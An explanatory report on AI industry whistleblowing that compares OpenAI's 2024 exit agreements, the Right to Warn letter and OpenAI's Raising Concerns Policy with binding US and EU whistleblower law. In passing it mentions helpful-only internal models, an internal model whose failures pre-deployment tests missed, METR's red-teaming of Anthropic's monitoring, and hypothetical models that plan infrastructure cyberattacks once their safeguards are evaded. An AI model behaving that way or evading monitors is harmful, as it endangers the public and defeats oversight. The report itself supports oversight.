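# AI companies' promises on employee speech and risk reporting, compared with binding law

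## Why warnings from employees matter and what keeps them quiet

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone able to act on it. In the AI industry, the word mostly refers to staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of these companies have promised, to varying degrees, to let staff criticise them, to provide a channel for reporting risks and not to punish those who use it. These promises are voluntary commitments, which no law required and which the company can usually change on its own. Legislators in the United States and Europe have passed or proposed legal duties that a company cannot withdraw. An employee deciding whether to speak needs to know which kind of assurance she has, because a promise the company can rewrite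 may offer little protection if it dismisses her.

### What only insiders can see

Once a product is on the market, outsiders can find its faults through user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). None of these covers a model that a company runs only for its own purposes, a practice known as internal deployment. Regulators therefore cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing starts.

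Internal models can also carry more risk than the public versions. Developers often keep "helpful-only" variants, which comply with any request, and may let an internal system read private code or launch training runs. The primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) cites evidence that companies sometimes use a system internally for a long time before they release it. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its staff used the Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026).

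OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that some staff with limited access to a model trained for long-running tasks saw failures that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited use. It chose to publish the episode in July 2026. Otherwise, the public would probably have had to rely on one of those employees to disclose it. Outsiders cannot count the cases that companies keep to themselves.

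AI companies sometimes let outsiders examine their systems. Charnock and colleagues mention David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But Rein needed Anthropic's permission, whereas employees are already inside the company and know what its unpublished test results mean.

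Experience in other industries suggests that insiders remain useful even where regulators already have strong powers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since its award programme began in 2012, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) cites a 2007 report that whistleblowers detected 43% of fraud cases in private corporations, compared with 19% for professional auditors. The 43% figure is old and comes from the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group. Fraud may also be easier to prove than a concern about an AI model, because investigators can check account books, while the concern may rest on a disputed interpretation of a test.

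### What holds staff back

The first obstacle is usually a contract. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing the company's confidential information, and every company with trade secrets has a fair reason to want one. A non-disparagement clause goes further and forbids criticising the company, even when the criticism is opinion or relies on public facts.

Suppose a researcher leaves an AI company and wants to write, "In an unpublished test last month, the new model planned a working attack on a power grid." An NDA would forbid this because the test result is confidential. If she instead wrote, "The company released its last model too early, and I would not trust it with a stronger one," she would reveal no secret, so only a non-disparagement clause would forbid it.

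Bullock and Arnold think there is some chance that courts would refuse to enforce either term against a genuine whistleblower, under state common law or existing whistleblower statutes. But they add that the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even when the lawsuit would fail.

AI companies have financial leverage over employees as well as contracts, because they pay staff partly in equity (shares or rights to shares). In 2024 news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. Unvested equity also gives the company leverage, since employees normally lose it if they lose their jobs. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, names forfeited equity as a form of retaliation that keeps employees from alerting the US government to dangerous activities.

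Most private employees in the United States work at will, which means that their employer may dismiss them at any time and for any reason that no law or contract forbids. An employee who challenges her dismissal therefore has to identify a specific law or contract term that the company broke. Most OpenAI staff work at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

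Employees may also keep quiet for fear of being blacklisted. Blacklisting means telling other employers not to hire someone, or disparaging the person so that they will not, and it does not require a formal list. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and many of their staff know one another, so a few private remarks could be enough to keep someone from being hired. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because rejected applicants seldom learn what a former manager said about them.

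### How an ordinary whistleblower law works

Whistleblower laws bar employers from using some of these methods to punish employees, but only for certain reports, called protected disclosures. Whether a report is protected depends on its subject, who receives it and whether the reporter reasonably believes it.

In the United States, whether the law protects an employee who reports a risk depends on both what she reports and whom she tells. The country has no general whistleblower law for private-sector employees. In TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws* (June 2024), Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, counted some 60 federal laws, each covering its own field, such as meat safety, tax evasion or airlines. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that protection tends to depend on following an established reporting protocol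 as well as on raising an appropriate topic. Telling a manager or a government agency usually qualifies, but telling a newspaper often does not, even when the law covers the topic.

The law can protect an employee's warning even if it turns out to be wrong. The US Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under more than twenty federal statutes. Under its investigators' manual, the employee generally needs only a good-faith, reasonable belief that a violation or hazard existed.

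Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting or other harm done to someone because they raised a concern. OSHA's test is whether the employer's action could discourage a reasonable employee from reporting. Moving someone to duller work can meet that test, as can isolating or mocking them if the treatment is severe enough. Employees have only 30 days to file a complaint under the general workplace-safety statute, and 180 days under some others. If the evidence supports the complaint, OSHA may require the employer to restore the employee's job, earnings and benefits.

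### Who must prove what

An employee who claims retaliation has to establish that she made a protected report, that the employer knew of it or suspected it, that she was harmed at work, and that the report caused the harm. Employers rarely write down that they dismissed someone for complaining, so investigators look at circumstances such as a short gap between the report and the dismissal, a change in a manager's tone, shifting explanations, or colleagues who kept their jobs after doing what she was supposedly dismissed for.

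Statutes differ in how strong the causal link must be. OSHA's manual distinguishes three tests, listed here from easiest to hardest for the employee to meet.

| Test | What the employee must show | How the employer can still win | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing factor | The report played some part in the decision | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report | Laws on financial fraud, nuclear safety, railways and aviation, among others |
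| Motivating factor | The report was a substantial factor | Proof that it would more likely than not have done the same | Six environmental laws |
| But-for cause | Without the report, the harm would not have happened | By defeating the employee's proof | The general workplace-safety law |

"Clear and convincing" evidence shows that a claim is highly probable or reasonably certain, a much higher standard than "more likely than not". Suppose a safety researcher is put on a redundancy list two months after she reported a failed test. Under the contributing-factor test, she must show that her report contributed to her selection, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have cut her post anyway. Under the but-for test, she must prove that the company would have kept her post if she had not made the report.

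The contributing-factor test favours employees by design, but its meaning is still in dispute. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that two leaders of a trading desk were pressing him to skew reports that he had to certify as independent. UBS dismissed him shortly afterwards, despite a recent strong performance review. He sued in 2014 and won before a jury, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because he had not been required to prove "retaliatory intent". In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling, holding that an employee must prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, but need not prove retaliatory intent.

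Murray then lost the verdict a second time. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. In February 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in Manhattan, held that this definition was too broad. One of its judges wrote that a contributing factor "must actually cause or help cause the termination decision". Insurance Journal (2025) reported that UBS no longer had to pay the $903,300 verdict or $1.77 million in legal bills. In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), Murray counted eight other appeals circuits that use the wording the Second Circuit rejected. OSHA's manual uses it too. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* docket page. The same facts may therefore be enough for an employee to win in one part of the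 country but not in New York. Murray's litigation also lasted more than ten years, even though the burden of proof was favorable to him.

### Dangerous but legal

Most whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers involve nothing illegal, so employees who report them may not be protected. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in June 2024 in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the gap has driven most of the legislation since.

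Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company that trains a model that outperforms its rivals. A routine internal test then reveals that users who get round the model's safeguards could have it plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release, the company adds protections that its own staff think are easy to evade, and it publicly misdescribes the test results. A creative prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but until then it is highly uncertain whether the company's conduct is illegal. Writing in mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee would have any legal recourse if she told a government agency in confidence and the company dismissed her.

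An employee has the best chance of legal protection if she reports a public misstatement by the company. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, told TechTarget that an employee might be protected for reporting that a company lied to its investors about AI risks, but not for reporting the catastrophic risk itself. Kohn was more hopeful. About 45 states, including California, recognise a public-policy exception to at-will dismissal, and he thinks it should cover a worker with a valid concern about catastrophic harm, even if she cannot prove a violation. He may be right, but the doctrine is broad and a court would apply it to her case only after she had lost her job, so it gives her little encouragement to speak.

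California's general whistleblower statute covers only reports of legal violations, but legislators have closed this gap for other workers. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point to protections for federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", protections for railway workers who report hazardous conditions, and a similar rule in Illinois.

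*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that an employee may struggle to meet a test that requires a "substantial and specific" danger, because experts disagree widely about how likely AI catastrophes are and when they might come. It cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would protect far more warnings, but it would also make it harder for a company to act against someone who uses a vague fear as an excuse to pass on valuable secrets. Bullock and Arnold see that risk in any law with too broad a scope, and they accept that a workable statute will probably leave highly speculative fears unprotected.

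### Reports by employees and reports by companies

Companies also report on themselves. They publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and some laws now require them to send confidential reports to regulators. California, for example, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Charnock and colleagues want such reports to cover, among other things, how long internal models run without human steering and whether the company has tried to fool its own monitoring.

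A company that reports on itself can release far more than any one employee could, without anyone risking their career, but it also chooses what to include. Kwon and Casper found that the California law gives the regulator summaries of risk, but neither the underlying test data nor an independent way to check the summaries. The staff who ran the tests will often be the people best placed to notice that a summary is wrong.

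Requiring companies to report risks can also change which employee disclosures the law protects. *Certified Safe* points out that ordinary whistleblower protections begin to apply once regulation makes particular conduct illegal. If the law requires a developer to report its risks truthfully, an employee who reveals that the developer concealed a bad test result is reporting a violation, and she does not have to prove how dangerous the model is.

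## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the open letter that followed

OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticizing the company and threatened their savings. The company had used these agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post that the researcher Adam Scholl co-wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety. The core document was a general release, in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer. OpenAI's version added a lifelong non-disparagement clause and several other restrictions.

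### What departing staff had to sign

People who signed agreed not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". They also agreed not to interfere with the company's relations with its staff, suppliers and investors, and to keep the agreement's terms secret forever. Anyone who broke these promises would be liable, without a cap, for all the damages OpenAI might incur.

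The secrecy clause made the rest of the agreement more effective. Former employees could not explain why they were not criticising the company, so outsiders could easily take their silence for contentment, and many current staff did not know what they would have to sign when they left.

Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, wrote in a passage quoted by Futurism that departing employees could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars, if they refused to sign or later broke the terms. OpenAI could also put pressure on people who kept their shares, because excluding them from sales could make their equity almost worthless. The shares do not trade on a public market, and a former employee who had moved to the evaluation organisation METR wrote in the comments on the LessWrong post that chances to sell came only occasionally.

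In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days before the offer expired. That gave them little time to find a lawyer, understand a long contract and weigh a lifelong duty against a large part of their wealth.

The agreements' effect on what people said is less clear. The former employee at METR had signed one, and legal advice she received later suggested that a court would probably not enforce it. She had assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she thought other pressures did more to keep people quiet. These included the ordinary duty of confidentiality and the informal power of AI companies, which can become less willing to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for her friends who still work there. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the LessWrong post had read the interference clause too broadly, and that OpenAI meant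 it only to stop people from taking its business relationships. But a cautious person who had signed could not be sure that a court would agree with her or Hilton.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked for two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, specialising in forecasting. He announced his resignation in April 2024 and declined to sign the exit agreement. On 11 May, replying to a LessWrong post by simeon_c, he estimated that the equity he had given up was worth about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI industry whistleblowers.

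Even at that price, Kokotajlo gained only a limited freedom to speak. He explained that he still had the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, but had not taken on any more. He wrote that he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI in future, although he was not yet sure what he would want to say.

His comment spread widely, and on 17 May Vox published Piper's first article on the agreements. AIWI reports that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on X that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised for the clause that allowed it to do so and wrote that he "did not know this was happening and I should have".

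On 22 May Vox published leaked company documents that cast doubt on this. As Gizmodo summarised them, Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that gave OpenAI power over former employees' equity. The signatures show that the clause had passed through top management and was not the work of an overzealous employee in the legal or personnel department. They do not prove that Altman knew about it, because an executive can sign a long document without studying every clause.

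### What OpenAI withdrew

On 23 May OpenAI sent a memo to former employees and shared it with current ones. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, the memo said OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the person had signed an exit agreement. The company also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork. It would release former employees from the clauses they had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

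Under a mutual clause, the employee and the company each promise not to criticise the other. The exception for these clauses has some logic, because releasing only the employee would leave the company with a one-sided duty. But people who could negotiate a mutual clause were probably more senior than most, so the exception may have kept quiet some of the people who knew most about how OpenAI made its decisions.

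OpenAI's accounts of how many people it released do not quite match. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported in May that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. In August a spokesperson said OpenAI had voided the provisions in May "for all current and former employees", according to a Washington Post story that the Press Herald republished as *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Either OpenAI had dropped the exception for mutual clauses by then, or the spokesperson left it out.

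The release emails also differed from person to person. In some, OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. Another released someone who had worked there in 2017 from only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. He noticed that he still could not reveal that the agreement existed, so he had to write back to OpenAI and get permission before announcing his release. The employee at METR questioned whether an email from the company alone was enough, because her original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties.

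Scholl and his co-authors estimated from an incomplete list of former staff that more than 500 people might have signed an exit agreement. When they wrote, only five had publicly reported being released, though most of the others may have seen no reason to announce it. They worried most about people who had since moved into safety evaluation or government AI policy, where the public might rely on their judgement of OpenAI. They invited anyone free of the agreement to say so publicly, which would make the silence of the rest more informative. One commenter replied that people in such jobs already avoid criticising particular companies to look impartial.

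William Saunders worked on safety research at OpenAI until February 2024. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, he noted that the company had still not clarified whether it might bar people who disparaged it from ever selling their shares. Such a bar would make OpenAI's promise not to cancel equity worth much less, because the owners could never turn their shares into money.

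### The complaint to the SEC

One or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers also filed a formal complaint about the contracts with the SEC in June 2024, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. Their lawyers sent the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, a letter dated 1 July, which became public on 13 July. The complaint relied on an SEC rule that forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. It did not ask the SEC to judge whether OpenAI's models were dangerous.

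The lawyers objected to four features of OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret, even though the agreements were evidence of the alleged violation.
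- Employees had to give up any SEC whistleblower award. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) also reported this waiver.

OpenAI had already promised to change its exit paperwork by then, but the lawyers argued that the promise should not end the matter, because the SEC had penalised other companies that had agreed to correct their contracts. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The reply did not address the alleged consent requirement or the waiver of awards.

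Members of Congress tried to check OpenAI's assurances. Five senators wrote to Altman in July. On 1 August Chuck Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, asked him for copies of the revised agreements, records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and the basis and outcome of any SEC investigation in that period. Records of such employee requests would suggest that staff believed they needed permission to talk to the government. Grassley's staff had already asked for records twice in July, and according to the Press Herald story OpenAI had not yet provided the employment agreements.

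The complaint has had no known public result. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to it, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. AIWI's case study, which covers events into 2026, found no disclosed action. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have investigated the contracts and closed the case without announcing it.

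### The Right to Warn letter

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* concerned what staff could tell people other than the SEC, whereas the SEC complaint was limited to what they could tell that agency. Thirteen people signed the letter on 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Hilton, and two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge.

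The signatories argue that AI companies have private knowledge of their own systems, which they have only weak obligations to share with governments and none to share with the public. The companies also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories do not think that special corporate structures can correct this. For instance, a non-profit board then controlled OpenAI. Until there is effective government oversight, they argue, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable, but confidentiality agreements prevent them from raising concerns with anyone except the company that may be causing the problem.

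The letter does not describe a particular dangerous model or failed test. Signatories who published internal evidence would have risked breaking the agreements they were complaining about. Kokotajlo was more direct in the New York Times, where he accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do anything a human can. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reprinted his remarks.

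### The four principles

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles. Saunders, one of the signatories, explained what information he thought each one covered.

| What the company would promise | Information covered | Who could hear it |
|---|---|---|
| No contract against risk-related criticism, and no use of vested equity to punish it | Public facts and personal opinions | Anyone |
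| A verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns | Confidential information related to the concern | The board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation |
| A culture of open criticism | Confidential information related to the concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | The public, as well as the three bodies above |
| No retaliation against people who go public after other processes have failed | Any confidential information related to the concern | The public |

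The promise about contracts would have ruled out OpenAI's exit agreements, at least where they covered criticism about risk. Saunders's version protects all criticism of the company. The published wording is narrower and would still let a company forbid former employees to complain about things such as their pay or their manager. Under either version, Kokotajlo would not have had to choose between his shares and his freedom to criticise.

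The anonymous process would change who receives a report. In Saunders's example of a bad system, a company runs a telephone line to a single board member, who can tell who is calling and can suppress anything embarrassing. In his good example, a report goes simultaneously to every director, to a regulator if the concern falls within its powers, and to a technical expert at a separate government body, so no single recipient could suppress it. "Verifiably" presumably means that employees could check for themselves that nobody can trace a report to them. Saunders also hopes that the independent organisation would be credible enough to warn the public that it had received several serious concerns on an issue, without revealing the details.

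A culture of open criticism is harder to define, and so harder to hold a company to. Saunders imagines a company whose managers openly tell staff that they do not care whether its AI systems make fair decisions. This principle would let an employee repeat that outside the company, which many confidentiality agreements would forbid even though it reveals nothing about how the technology works. He also describes a company that invites staff to post candidly about their safety work but quietly reprimands those who post anything negative, so outsiders see only praise despite the official policy of openness.

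The signatories accept that once a company has an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns, employees should use it before going public. In Saunders's example, a company gives itself 30 days to respond to a concern. If an employee hears nothing by then, she may talk to a reporter, as long as she reveals as little confidential information as possible. Until a company has such a process, the signatories want employees to remain free to go straight to the public. This gives the company a reason to build a good process quickly, since it otherwise has no say in where employees take their concerns.

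### How the companies replied

OpenAI replied without committing to the four principles. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its record on safety and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She pointed to a telephone line, open since April 2024, on which staff could raise concerns anonymously at any hour, and to a new safety and security committee. The line met part of the request for an anonymous process, but the signatories had also asked for a route to regulators and to an independent organisation. Google did not respond to requests for comment.

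Daniel Ziegler, who signed the letter after leaving OpenAI in 2021, told CNN that outsiders would find it hard to judge how seriously the company took its safety commitments, given the commercial pressure to move quickly. In August Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted current and former employees "to be able to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so".

The signatories who gave their names do not seem to have been shut out of the industry. AIWI reports that Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind and that Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic. But they were established researchers with public support, so their careers are weak evidence of what would happen to a junior employee who spoke out alone.

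### Would staff leak trade secrets?

An AI company could object that these principles would let employees give valuable secrets to competitors or hostile governments under the pretext of a warning. This objection is weak against the ban on non-disparagement clauses, because opinions and public facts are not secrets. The anonymous process would pass confidential material only to a few recipients, and Saunders wants the independent organisation to have a duty to protect it. The principle on open criticism does not extend to disclosing trade secrets.

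Saunders defines a trade secret as information about how a system works that another organisation could use to copy it, weakening the company's competitive position. Confidential information is much broader and covers any non-public fact about the company. It includes internal arguments and safety measures that give no commercial advantage, so a company that treats all confidential information as trade secrets can present almost any criticism as theft.

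The distinction is less helpful when the evidence for a concern is itself secret. Suppose a researcher believes that a dangerous ability is only months away because she has seen a new training method work. She cannot fully explain her fear without describing the method. The letter's last principle would let her do so in public, but only after she had tried the other routes and they had failed. The signatories do not specify who decides whether a process has failed. An employee might call it a failure when the board considers her concern carefully and disagrees. Saunders would protect people who claim in public that the process failed, but not someone who ignores a working process and posts intellectual property online. A company adopting the principle would need a clearer test, such as a fixed deadline for a reasoned reply, and preferably an outsider to apply it.

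Federal law already contains a similar compromise between secrecy and reporting. The SEC whistleblowers' law firm also cited the Defend Trade Secrets Act, according to Whistleblower Network News. That act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The protection does not extend to public disclosures or to concerns that don't involve suspected illegality.

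### Can a promise replace a statute?

The signatories would probably concede most of the second objection, that a voluntary promise is no substitute for a law. Saunders describes the four points as principles he wants both laws and company policies to move toward. The letter's argument also depends on the absence of effective government oversight, so it supports voluntary principles as a stopgap and gives no reason to prefer them to legislation.

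The history of the exit agreements strengthens the objection. OpenAI gave up its threat to vested equity a day after the first Vox article, though no court or regulator had ordered it to. The company decided whom to release, how to word the releases and what exceptions to make. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) attributes the retreat to media coverage and notes that the law gave Kokotajlo little protection. That coverage depended on Kokotajlo's willingness to risk most of his family's wealth and on someone leaking the documents, neither of which employees at other companies can count on.

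OpenAI's promises also left other developers free to use similar contracts, and at least one had done so. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on LessWrong that his company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since 1 June. He said that it would not enforce the existing terms and that people bound by them were free to say they had signed.

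A company's promise can nevertheless cover speech that many statutes leave out, such as a warning to a newspaper. The letter's signatories wanted companies to tolerate such public warnings, including some that reveal confidential information. Even after a whistleblower law passes, an employee who wants to warn the public may therefore still depend on her company's promise, unless the law also protects public disclosures.

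## The policies that AI companies have written since

Since the open letter, OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on how staff can raise concerns, while most of their competitors keep theirs private. OpenAI's rules are the most detailed. OpenAI (2026) issued its 13-page Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January. The policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, and it sets separate procedures for misconduct and "AI safety concerns". Misconduct is behaviour that breaks a law, a regulation or a company policy, or endangers health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, for example because a model has weak safeguards.

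### Two reports inside OpenAI

Suppose an engineer discovers that a colleague deliberately deleted a failed result from a safety test that company policy requires. This is misconduct because the colleague intentionally broke a policy on safe development. The engineer can tell her manager, the personnel or legal department, the security investigators, or Compliance, which oversees the handling of reported concerns. She can also report anonymously through the company's Integrity Line, orally or in writing.

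OpenAI aims to acknowledge the engineer's report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the report to an investigator, who collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. If the allegation is serious, the company may also inform the board's audit committee. The investigator then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the engineer receives an update within 30 days of her report. OpenAI may also ask some people whether they have suffered retaliation, 30 to 45 days after it closes a case. It reserves this check for certain types of complaint, such as harassment and discrimination, so the engineer may not be asked.

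Suppose a researcher believes that a forthcoming model's safeguards are too weak to stop people from using it for cyberattacks, but her team has heard her out and decided to go ahead. Nobody has broken a rule, so her concern is an AI safety concern. OpenAI prefers staff to raise such concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions, but she can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

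Compliance reviews her concern with experts on the subject. They are supposed to check whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information, which is narrower than checking whether the model is safe. If they are satisfied, the review can end, even if the researcher still thinks the decision is dangerous. Otherwise Compliance may take the matter to senior leaders, to the company's Safety Advisory Group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The Safety Advisory Group may not be able to settle the matter, because OpenAI's leaders can override it. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists removing that power as its first recommendation for OpenAI.

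OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. The company sets no deadline for it and promises only to tell the researcher when it has ended.

OpenAI has some reason to treat the two reports differently. An investigator can establish whether someone deleted a test result, but experts may honestly disagree about how strong a safeguard needs to be. A company would struggle to function if it opened an inquiry every time an employee lost such an argument. However, many of the most serious AI risks involve this kind of judgement. OpenAI's procedure is weakest for reports that depend on it, and ordinary whistleblower law also gives staff the least help with those reports.

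The boundary between the two procedures is also unclear. OpenAI gives noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an example of an AI safety concern, but treats intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. The procedure may therefore depend on whether the violation was intentional, which the person reporting it often cannot know. An employee who is unsure would do better to report possible misconduct, since that can lead to an investigator and a deadline. OpenAI invites such reports even from people who doubt that what they saw was serious enough.

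### Whom OpenAI staff may tell outside

OpenAI tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without notifying the company first, and it promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith. Outside authorities include law enforcement, regulators such as the SEC, legislators such as members of Congress, and any government body legally authorised to receive reports. OpenAI also mentions the California attorney general's hotline, which takes reports of "potentially catastrophic safety issues". The researcher with doubts about the safeguards could therefore tell a public official, even though nobody has broken a rule.

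The researcher could not safely give a journalist the unpublished test results. The press is not on the list of outside authorities, and OpenAI's examples of misconduct include "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks". The same rule would apply to disclosures to an outside safety organisation such as METR, which is not a public authority. It is less clear whether staff could go to a government testing body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which does not enforce any law and would qualify only if some law authorised it to receive their reports. If the researcher leaked her concern, OpenAI could open a misconduct investigation into her, even though the concern itself had received only an informal review.

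The ban on disclosure applies to confidential information, so it would not stop her from writing that she disagrees with the launch. But the policy probably would not protect her if she did. OpenAI defines retaliation as punishment for using rights the policy grants, and outside the European Union these rights cover internal reports and reports to authorities.

In the post that accompanied the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Citing national security, it said that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. The policy itself is stricter, because it forbids unauthorised disclosure of any confidential information, not only trade secrets.

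Staff in the European Union may have another option. In an appendix for EU countries where it has at least 50 employees, OpenAI acknowledges that the law may protect someone who goes public in any of three situations:

- She has already reported internally or to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit.
- She reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
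- She reasonably believes that telling an authority would expose her to retaliation or allow someone to hide or destroy the evidence.

An employee in Europe may therefore be protected for a disclosure that OpenAI would treat as misconduct if a colleague in San Francisco made it.

### What OpenAI changed after 2024

OpenAI first published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. The three-page version from OpenAI (2024) is marked "v.10.2024", and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives the same month. OpenAI's post of 12 January 2026 can be mistaken for the first publication because it opens with "we're publishing our Raising Concerns Policy". The company had some kind of internal policy before October 2024, since it cited one that July in its response to the SEC complaint.

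| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about a launch or policy decision | Goes to the team responsible for the subject | Compliance reviews safety concerns and may take them as high as a board committee |
| Acknowledgement | No deadline | Two business days for misconduct |
| Update | Case by case | 30 days for misconduct |
| Outside recipients | Agencies that enforce laws | Also legislators and bodies authorised to receive reports |
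| Anonymous reports | Staff must not try to identify the reporter | OpenAI cannot see identifying metadata, but the explicit ban is gone |

The new procedure for safety concerns is an improvement, because in 2024 the researcher's complaint might have gone straight back to the people whose decision she was questioning. OpenAI still promises to respect requests for anonymity, but its policy no longer bans unmasking anonymous reporters. This is a step backwards, since a manager can sometimes guess who wrote a report from its contents, even without metadata.

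AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. It found that the new version addressed eight of them at least partly, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI may have made some of these changes anyway, because it told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived.

AIWI found no way to appeal against an outcome in OpenAI's policy, and no evidence that Compliance is independent of the legal department and executives. OpenAI also leaves it unclear whether an employee could enforce the promise not to retaliate, beyond the rights she already has by law. The company could claim attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential, over its discussions of her report. She might then be unable to get the evidence she needed to prove retaliation. AIWI also noted that the policy lacks some commitments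 that California law requires, such as monthly updates to the person who reported.

AIWI advises people with serious concerns to consult an independent lawyer before they use any company's internal channel. To support this advice, it says elsewhere that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involved people who had first reported internally. But about three-quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers also reported internally first, so the 95% probably largely reflects how common that is. Seeing a lawyer first is still sensible, because an employee cannot take back a report.

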